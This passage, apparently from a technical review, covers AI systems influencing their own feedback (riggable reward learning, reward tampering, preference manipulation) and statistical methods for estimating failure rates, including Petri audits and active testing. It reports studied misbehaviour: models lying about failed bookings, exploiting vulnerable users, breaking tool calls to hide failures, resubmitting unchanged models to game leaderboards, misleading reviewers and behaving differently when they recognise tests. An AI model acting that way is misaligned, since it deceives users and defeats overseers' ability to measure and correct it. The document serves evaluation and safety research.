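Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain the corrected agent's counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the agent can write the contents itself. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximize the reward function that someone would have written if it had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

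The general version uses a fixed default policy $\pi_0$. For each possible environment, it works out which goals the original process would have reached if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The agent's real actions do not appear in this formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default policy is to walk to the mother.

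But choosing the default policy also means choosing whose answer counts. If the default policy had the agent walk to the father, medicine would become the correct goal in the first gridworld case. The developer therefore needs a default they can trust to produce honest, representative feedback.

The question must also be well defined. "Asking a parent" is simple on a grid, but a real-world developer would have to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* shows how easily a process can become riggable with the example of a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. The bot cannot influence who knows the password if it can send only a fixed request for it, but if it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them in.

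The hardest problem is that people want to correct an AI system after seeing what it does, but Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify at run time will "almost certainly be riggable". Avoiding this would require settling many questions before the agent starts. They leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and change.

They also describe an algebraic remedy that adjusts the reward function after each action to cancel any expected shift. It can produce the same strange goals as the equivalence theorem, such as maximizing 1.5 times one reward function minus 0.5 times another.

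### Replies from research on causal incentives

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem with causal diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a causal chain runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If no such chain passes through the user's feedback, the agent gains nothing by tampering with that feedback.

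Their example is a grid where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A visit to the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also alter the reward settings itself. Three designs lead to different behaviour:

- A standard agent changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function, and plans for later changes to it, avoids the user and collects rocks.
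- An agent that also judges by its current reward function, but plans as though it would never change, neither avoids the user nor alters the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds.

An agent built on the third design lets people correct it but does not prepare for the correction. To get an agent that does prepare, Everitt and colleagues consider two uninfluenceable designs. One treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. The designer has to specify how feedback relates to that fact, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the relationship from data. The other design, the counterfactual remedy, avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn how people would have updated its reward function.

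Neither design gives the agent a reason to bias the answer, but both give it a reason to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. A counterfactual agent might also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose a user notices a harmful side effect of the agent's work and tells it to stop. If the default policy would never have caused the side effect, the user would never have given that instruction, so the agent may disregard it. This is a serious weakness because people most need to correct an agent when its own actions have revealed a problem. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest also designing the agent not to resist changes to its learning process, so that people can switch off the counterfactual scheme.

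*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes a narrower approach, letting an agent respond to something delicate, such as a person's preferences, without using it as a means to an end. In one test, a person blocks a short path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The modified agent plans as though the person would stay put whatever it did, so it takes the longer path.

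### When preferences really change

The child example assumes that the correct goal is fixed, but people's preferences also change for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. They find that each one either lets the system influence the person in undesirable ways or is too cautious to be useful.

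In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it would change his mind, and he would rate each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them would get a positive total from the third theory onwards. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would work to keep him believing in them.

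The counterfactual remedy corresponds to judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it. This prevents the system from choosing the preferences by which it is judged, but can still reward it for changing people. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who dreams of becoming a poet but would never do so without encouragement, and would hate the life if he tried it. Without the system, he would keep the dream, so a system that served that preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

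A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person prefers to inaction. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline policy. The appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context, so people would still have to choose it.

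### Language models and the feedback they receive

If misleading a user earns a language model better ratings, training on those ratings makes misleading answers more common. This happens even though the model has no explicit list of candidate goals, and even if it doesn't plan to influence anyone.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In another, it steered undecided users towards harmful actions because those who took them gave higher ratings later in the conversation. This is the closest example to the child's choice of parent, since the model influences the person whose ratings determine its reward.

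In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference.

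The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter also selected which conversations the model learned from, and the manipulation that remained was the kind the filter failed to recognize.

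The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic. The effect also varies with the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of three of these environments. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the settings for advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72). The therapy prompts described the user's vulnerability outright, whereas in the other two settings the model had to infer it from how the user wrote. The models are small and old by late 2026 standards, so these trends may not hold for current ones.

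*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a related problem that arose with real users. The company Cursor retrains a coding model on user interactions as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data.

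Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt earns 0. The model then does better on average by breaking the command whenever its chance of success is below one half. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate, a model that attempts every task should succeed on 55% of them. If it breaks its commands on all the hard tasks, the success rate in the remaining data is 90%.

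The same model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures and the second by changing the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the opposite bias. Users of its chatbots often gave no thumbs-up to early clarifying questions, so models that predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. These models also picked up the flattery common at the end of conversations. The developers stopped using the predictions as a direct training target and kept them only as an extra score for ranking answers.

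Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because they are trying to get work done and notice when a model fails. This is plausible for broken commands, but less so for the simulated therapy users, who were satisfied with the harmful answers.

### How far the toy results carry over

These cases support the basic prediction that a system will influence its feedback when it benefits from doing so. The gridworld numbers do not generalize, since they depend on invented rewards and on an agent that knows exactly how each answer will change its goal. The theorems also describe an agent that picks the best possible policy, while training reinforces only behaviour that a model already tries.

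The timing also differs. The child learns its goal and pursues it in the same episode, whereas developers often train a reward model first and then hold it fixed while they train the language model. The language model cannot change its reward function during that stage. But if developers collect new feedback on the trained model and repeat the process, the model's behavior can influence the next reward model. Cursor completes this cycle within hours. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply in some form when data collection and learning are separate, but they leave the details open.

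Even with frequent retraining, an answer usually gets credit only for ratings in its own conversation, not for making a later version's goal easier to achieve. Optimizing over longer periods could reward that influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training.

A model that understood its training well enough might also shape its own training data on purpose. To do this, it would need, among other things, to be sensitive to what the training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this sensitivity in versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late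 version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment did not test whether the models would try to change what the grader rewards.

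## Estimating failure rates when an AI or a search picks the tests

A tester may want to know whether an AI system can fail in a certain way, or how often it will. If one conversation in a million leads a model to explain how to make a poison, a search might still find such a conversation on its fiftieth attempt. That shows the model can fail this way, but the search's hit rate of one in fifty doesn't measure how often users will get such an answer.

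OpenAI has published figures showing a large gap between the two rates. Its standard safety tests include "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared results on these prompts with the model's behavior in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 29.4% of the challenging prompts on harassment. In real use, it produced harassment in 0.07% of replies (70.4 per 100,000), about 1/400 of the test rate.

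The ratio varies between models, which makes it hard to correct for. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in seven of those cases, moved in the opposite direction in three, and showed no change in three.

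Part of the problem may be that prompts were chosen for the set based on earlier models' failures. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of all prompts, independently of each other. On a set made up of the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second only 1% of the time, although they are equally reliable.

### How an AI auditor looks for failures

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the search. An audit runs as follows:

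1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation or behaviour to test.
2. An auditor model makes a plan and starts talking to the target model. It plays the user, invents tools for the target to use and makes up their results.
3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other traits, and picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to read.

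Earlier results influence almost every step, so the share of audits with a bad score is a hit rate, meaning how often the search finds bad behaviour. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target model, giving 362 transcripts per target. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly when compared with one another, because their level depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

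The first version had 111 seeds, and the second added 70. Suppose that 20 of the original seeds gave a model an opportunity to deceive someone, and it did so in half of those. Its deception rate would be 10/111, or 9%. If none of the new seeds offered such an opportunity, the rate would fall to 10/181, or 5.5%, with no change in the model. Users can also run any subset of the seeds, according to the tool's current documentation (Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*), so two published scores may come from different sets of seeds.

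Comparisons between models are safer, but they also depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose model A deceives in 50% of workplace scenarios and 10% of medical ones, while model B deceives in 20% and 40%. With 30 workplace seeds and 10 medical ones, A's overall deception rate is 40% and B's is 25%. With 10 workplace seeds and 30 medical ones, A's rate is 20% and B's is 35%.

Inverse-probability weighting would require knowing how likely the auditor was to produce each conversation and how likely that conversation is in real use. The auditor is a language model, so its output probabilities could in principle supply the first, but nobody knows the second for a long invented conversation. Even grouping the conversations by scenario is difficult. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that by default the auditor invents new documents, new user replies and sometimes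 new software around the target in each run, so repetitions of a scenario are hard to compare.

A failure that an auditor finds still shows that the model can fail that way. Audits can also help explain failures if the researcher changes one factor at a time. Anthropic placed models in fictional organizations whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing and measured how often the models tried to report it. They did so less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the organization's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Researchers can learn all this without knowing how often a model will come across such files at work.

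### Resubmitting for a luckier score

A search can also run over training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. All the agents could see the scores on a shared leaderboard.

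The best method for each problem came from roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues note. If every method were equally good and each score had a typical error of 2 points, the best of 150 scores would be about 5 points too high. The methods did differ in quality, so part of the best method's lead was real.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model, and one described the score as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". With an error of 2 points, the best score from five submissions of the same model will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

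Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, or 2.4%. This rate doesn't measure the share of agents that ever cheated or the share of winning methods that were fraudulent. Twenty-six of these methods were repeat submissions (1.6% of all methods), ten imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer, with some falling into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

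The 2.4% also includes only the cases the monitor caught. If it caught four out of five, the real figure would be 3%. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged attempts, but this does not remove the upward bias, because luck usually inflates the best of 150 scores even when every attempt is honest.

They dealt with that bias by keeping other tests hidden from the agents, including a held-out benchmark for each problem. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores could no longer serve as a final test of the chosen method. They used Petri for that test because nothing had been selected using it.

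In a later experiment, an agent optimized directly for Petri scores. The best of its more than 50 attempts scored 65%, compared with 72% for the finished commercial model. Petri was no longer an independent test in that experiment, so some of the 65% may be luck.

A search will also exploit any leniency in the tests meant to restrain it. A method failed the check on general abilities only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions, a method could drop by up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The winning methods followed instructions less well in all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to have produced drops in all ten.

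### How a test set wears out

Scores alone can reveal something about a test's hidden answers, even to someone who never sees the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 100 sets of random answers and receives a score for each. A random set typically scores 1.3 points above or below 50%. The participant reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 on each question. The vote will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

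The reusable holdout, a method from 2015, limits this leak. An analyst works on a training set and sends each question about the holdout to a program that controls access to it. The program compares the answers on the two datasets, adding random noise to the comparison. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and counts the question toward a fixed limit. An analyst who doesn't overfit can therefore ask a great many questions, but one who keeps overfitting soon reaches the limit and needs new data.

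Blum and Hardt applied such techniques to competition leaderboards, as Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation*. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. This would have discouraged the agents from resubmitting. With an error of 1 point and a margin of 3, the score from a second run of an unchanged model would be announced in fewer than 2% of cases.

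These methods protect the questions but not the choice of topics. Truong and colleagues study a developer who learns which kinds of task a benchmark covers and trains only on those. They prove that no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out some tasks that matter. They propose drawing the scored tasks at random from a private collection, so that the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. Scoring more tasks per round gives a steadier score but also reveals more of the tasks. If there are 1,000 possible tasks and each round reveals ten, their upper bound on the harm from this leakage exceeds the largest possible harm after 34 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. The evaluator therefore has to keep adding new kinds of task.

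### Choosing tests when the weights are known

In the running example, where 90% of real tasks are easy with a failure rate of 1% and 10% are hard with a failure rate of 20%, chosen tests with known weights gave a slightly better estimate than random ones. A formula shows how far this can go. Let $W_h$ be the share of real use that belongs to type $h$, $r_h$ its failure rate and $n_h$ the number of tests of that type. The weighted estimate of the overall rate has a standard error of

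$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h}}.$$

For 1,000 tests, this gives:

| Share of hard tests | Standard error | Random tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 points | 170 |
| 10% | 0.50 points | 1,130 |
| 31% | 0.41 points | 1,680 |
| 50% | 0.44 points | 1,460 |
| 80% | 0.65 points | 670 |

Even the sample in the 10% row is slightly better than a plain random sample, because it fixes the number of hard tests at 100 instead of leaving it to chance. The best share of hard tests is 31%, given by Neyman allocation, which makes the number of tests of each type proportional to $W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$. With 80% hard tests, only 200 easy tests represent most of real use, so the estimate is worse than a random sample's.

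Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates, which the tester doesn't know beforehand. A poor guess at these rates makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every type gets some tests and the tests within each type are chosen at random.

### Active testing

Active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the guesses with a second model and applies them to individual test items. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

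1. A surrogate model predicts the correct answer for every item in a pool of unlabelled tests.
2. The tester compares these predictions with the target model's answers to estimate the target's loss on each item.
3. The tester draws an item with probability proportional to its estimated loss and obtains the correct answer from a reliable source, such as a human expert.
4. In the original version, the surrogate learns from the new label, and the cycle repeats.
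5. The final estimate uses the LURE weights derived earlier for active learning, which remove the bias from unequal selection.

Retraining the surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation. Berrada and colleagues used a language model as the surrogate, gave it a few labelled examples in its prompt, and left it unchanged. On several text classification tasks, this usually cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random testing. The surrogate could be ten times smaller than the model being tested. The method did badly in one case, where many of the dataset's official labels were wrong.

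Drawing items in proportion to their expected loss is ideal if the surrogate can predict each loss. With pass-or-fail tests, it can often predict only the probability of failure, and the rule then draws too many of the items likely to fail. In the running example, the rule would put 69% of the tests on hard tasks and have a standard error of 0.53 points, the same as random sampling. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the failure rate would put about a third of the tests on hard tasks and reduce the standard error to 0.42 points.

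Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that active testing with LURE weights did not beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers. Neither of the two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty they tried helped. If the surrogate is confident about an item on which the target is unsure, the tester is unlikely to draw that item, and when the tester does draw it, its large weight dominates the estimate.

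The two papers also measure error differently. Berrada and colleagues report the median squared error over repeated runs, while Liu and colleagues report the mean. An occasional very bad estimate can raise the mean a lot but has little effect on the median, which could account for part of the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues instead have a smaller model answer every question ten times, sort the questions into five groups by how varied its answers are, and sample at random within each group. Groups with more varied answers get somewhat more tests. A constant in the formula stops any group's sampling rate from exceeding another's by more than two thirds, so no result can have a very large weight. The method cut the mean squared error by up to 28% on four benchmarks with 70 labels each, and saved 23% of the labels on average. The gains are modest, but the method still works when the small model's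 guesses are poor.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate for an active test than for a random one. Berrada and colleagues estimated it by resampling the weighted results, which ignores how earlier labels influenced later draws. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few human judgements

Running the tests is often easy, and having people decide whether each answer was a failure takes more work. An AI judge can label thousands of answers, but its mistakes bias the estimated failure rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's error on a small random sample that people have labeled and subtracts that error from the estimate.

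Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers that the judge marks as failures in a large random set of $n$. In a separate random set of $m$ answers, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ a person's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

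Suppose the judge marks 620 of 20,000 answers as failures, or 3.1%. In 1,000 other answers, the judge marks 31 and people mark 29, so the judge's rate is 0.2 points too high and the corrected estimate is 2.9%. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y - Y)}{m}.$$

The first term is small because $n$ is large. The second depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, so the judge has to be accurate on individual answers and not just on average. The next table assumes a true failure rate of 2.9% and the same sample sizes. For the last column, the analyst multiplies the judge's verdicts in both parts of the formula by a factor below 1, chosen to minimize the variance.

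| Judge | Rate by the judge alone | Standard error, corrected | Standard error, corrected and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, 1,000 human labels | | 0.53 points | |
| Flags 90% of failures and 0.5% of passes | 3.1% | 0.30 points | 0.28 points |
| Flags 95% of failures and 3% of passes | 5.7% | 0.57 points | 0.40 points |

With the careful judge, 1,000 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 3,000 would alone. The other judge catches more failures, but its false alarms outnumber the real failures it finds. The plain correction removes its bias but gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Scaling the judge's contribution solves this, because the scaling factor can fall to zero if the judge is useless. For rare failures, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching every case.

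The people have to label a random sample. If they checked only the answers the careful judge flagged, they would remove its false alarms but never see the tenth of failures it missed, and the estimate would settle at 2.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that stays valid when the mix of cases shifts, given an assumption about the judge. Such a correction can work if the judge misses the same share of failures and raises the same share of false alarms in both mixes. This is doubtful when a search picked the cases, since it may have found answers that are unusually hard to judge.

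*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people rate individual documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. The paper tests this extension on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a system passes $n$ random tests, its true failure rate $r$ could still be above zero. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%, so a service that handles a million conversations a day could still have about 3,000 daily failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

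The rule works only if the number of tests is fixed in advance and the judge recognizes every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Williams and colleagues accounted for weaker detection when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. They assumed their audit would notice a new type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Their limit was 0.00286%, or $20/n$, almost seven times the simple rule's $3/n$.

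Importance sampling can measure much rarer events if the tester knows the probabilities involved. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a specific question. The method creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collects answers from that version and weights each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. A tester can calculate both probabilities because both versions are language models.

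Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one in five. In 500 answers, the unsafe version produces about 100 harmful ones. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is $100/(500 \times 2{,}000)$, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. The paper reports estimates of this size from 500 samples. However, the method measures only the risk for a given question, not how often users will ask it. It can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model might give but the unsafe version almost never gives.

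*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the variety of questions by estimating how likely each test question is to produce the behaviour, measuring how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of questions, and extending that trend to the scale of real use. The forecast can go beyond the $3/n$ limit only because it assumes that the trend continues and that the test questions resemble future ones. The paper lists checking the fit and adding uncertainty estimates as future work.

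### Untested cases and disputed mixes

Because weighted estimates count excluded items as having zero loss, as Farquhar and colleagues showed, a tester who leaves a region out is assuming that the system never fails there. A worst-case bound drops that assumption. If a share $u$ of real use is untested and the failure rate in the rest is $r$, the overall rate lies between

$$(1-u)\,r \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,r + u.$$

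With $u = 2\%$ and $r = 2.9\%$, the range is 2.8% to 4.8%, which may be precise enough for an ordinary failure rate. But suppose the tester is looking for a severe failure and has seen none in 1,000 random tests of the other 98%. The upper limit is then $0.98 \times 0.3\% + 2\%$, or 2.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested 2%. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower the limit only to 2.03%, while a few hundred tests in the untested part would help far more.

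Such gaps are common. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments, business accounts and programming tools from their main study for privacy and technical reasons. They say their estimates apply best to the remaining traffic.

People may also disagree about what the target distribution should be. If hard tasks could make up anywhere from 5% to 20% of future use, the failure rate in the running example could be anywhere from 1.95% to 4.8%. More tests won't settle this, so a report should give the failure rate for each type of task and let readers weight the rates by the mix of tasks they expect. This works only if the system behaves the same way within each type. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

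Researchers also disagree about what to test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a language model what it would do. An agent in that situation would have to piece the facts together from long, cluttered emails and files, and it could act through tools instead of choosing from a list. They call their evidence preliminary. If they are right, even a random sample of questionnaire items would give the failure rate for answering questionnaires rather than for acting as an agent.

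### When the model recognizes the test

All these methods assume that a system would behave the same way if the test situation were real. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, and no weighting can correct that, because the data don't include how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognized the test.

Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each of several established test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model may notice less while working than when asked, but its reasoning also mentioned how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of conversations in the alignment tests and in only 0.12% of real ones.

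A tester can handle this problem too with a worst-case bound, by counting every recognizable test as a failure. If 5% of tests are recognizable and the model fails on 2.9% of the others, the failure rate could be as high as 7.8%. If 99% are recognizable, the bound is above 99%, and the tester learns almost nothing about the real rate.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the conversations more realistic by revising the seeds and adding a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. The changes made Claude models say less often that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47%. Some models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but their behaviour may not have improved. The temptations now came later, among more ordinary material, and the models sometimes missed them.

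With version 3, Anthropic handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and added an option to run tests with the instructions and software that a model has in real use. This realism may not be enough to keep models from suspecting a test, because Claude models often mistake real but harmful situations for tests, as Anthropic notes in a related study of audits.

### What a reserved random sample can support

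A reserved random sample is a set of tests drawn at random from the target distribution, without any influence from the system. Suppose a tester can run 3,000 tests, lets a search choose 2,000 of them and draws the other 1,000 at random. In the running example, about 29 of the reserved tests would fail, which gives an estimated failure rate of 2.9% with a standard error of 0.53 percentage points. This estimate does not depend on what the search did, so the tester does not need to know the search's selection probabilities.

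The reserved tests can also check the search's weighted results. If the search picked the most difficult of the hard tasks, weighting by type would give 4.9%, as in the first version of this example. That differs from the reserved sample's estimate by 2 percentage points, nearly four times that sample's standard error, so the tester would know that the weights were wrong.

The reserved failures also show how much the search has missed. If the search had found the type of problem behind 25 of the 29 reserved failures, about 14% of failures in real use would be of types it had missed. With so few failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 4% to 32%, but the search alone could not have given any estimate.

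OpenAI's deployment simulation is the closest existing large-scale practice. Williams and colleagues drew a uniform random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The GPT-5.2 copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, and almost the same share of real ones. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases described at the start of this section.

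The simulation's estimates of actual rates were less reliable. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, its estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 11, and it was no better overall. It did better when rates changed a lot. The largest error was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulated and the real software. Such a difference can make a sample unrepresentative even when its conversations are chosen at random, and a confidence interval for sampling error doesn't cover it.

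Outsiders have no access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their estimates with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to check a claim that a rate has fallen by a third.

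Once a developer has looked at the results from a reserved sample and changed the model in response, the same tests will make the new version look better than it is, so the developer needs a fresh sample for the next final estimate. Someone other than the system has to draw that sample, and the results should stay sealed until the developer has stopped making changes.

If all 1,000 reserved tests pass, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. For a failure that would be unacceptable even once in a million conversations, that bound is 3,000 times too high. The tester then has to rely on search, which can prove that the failure is possible but, if it finds nothing, can't show how rare the failure is.
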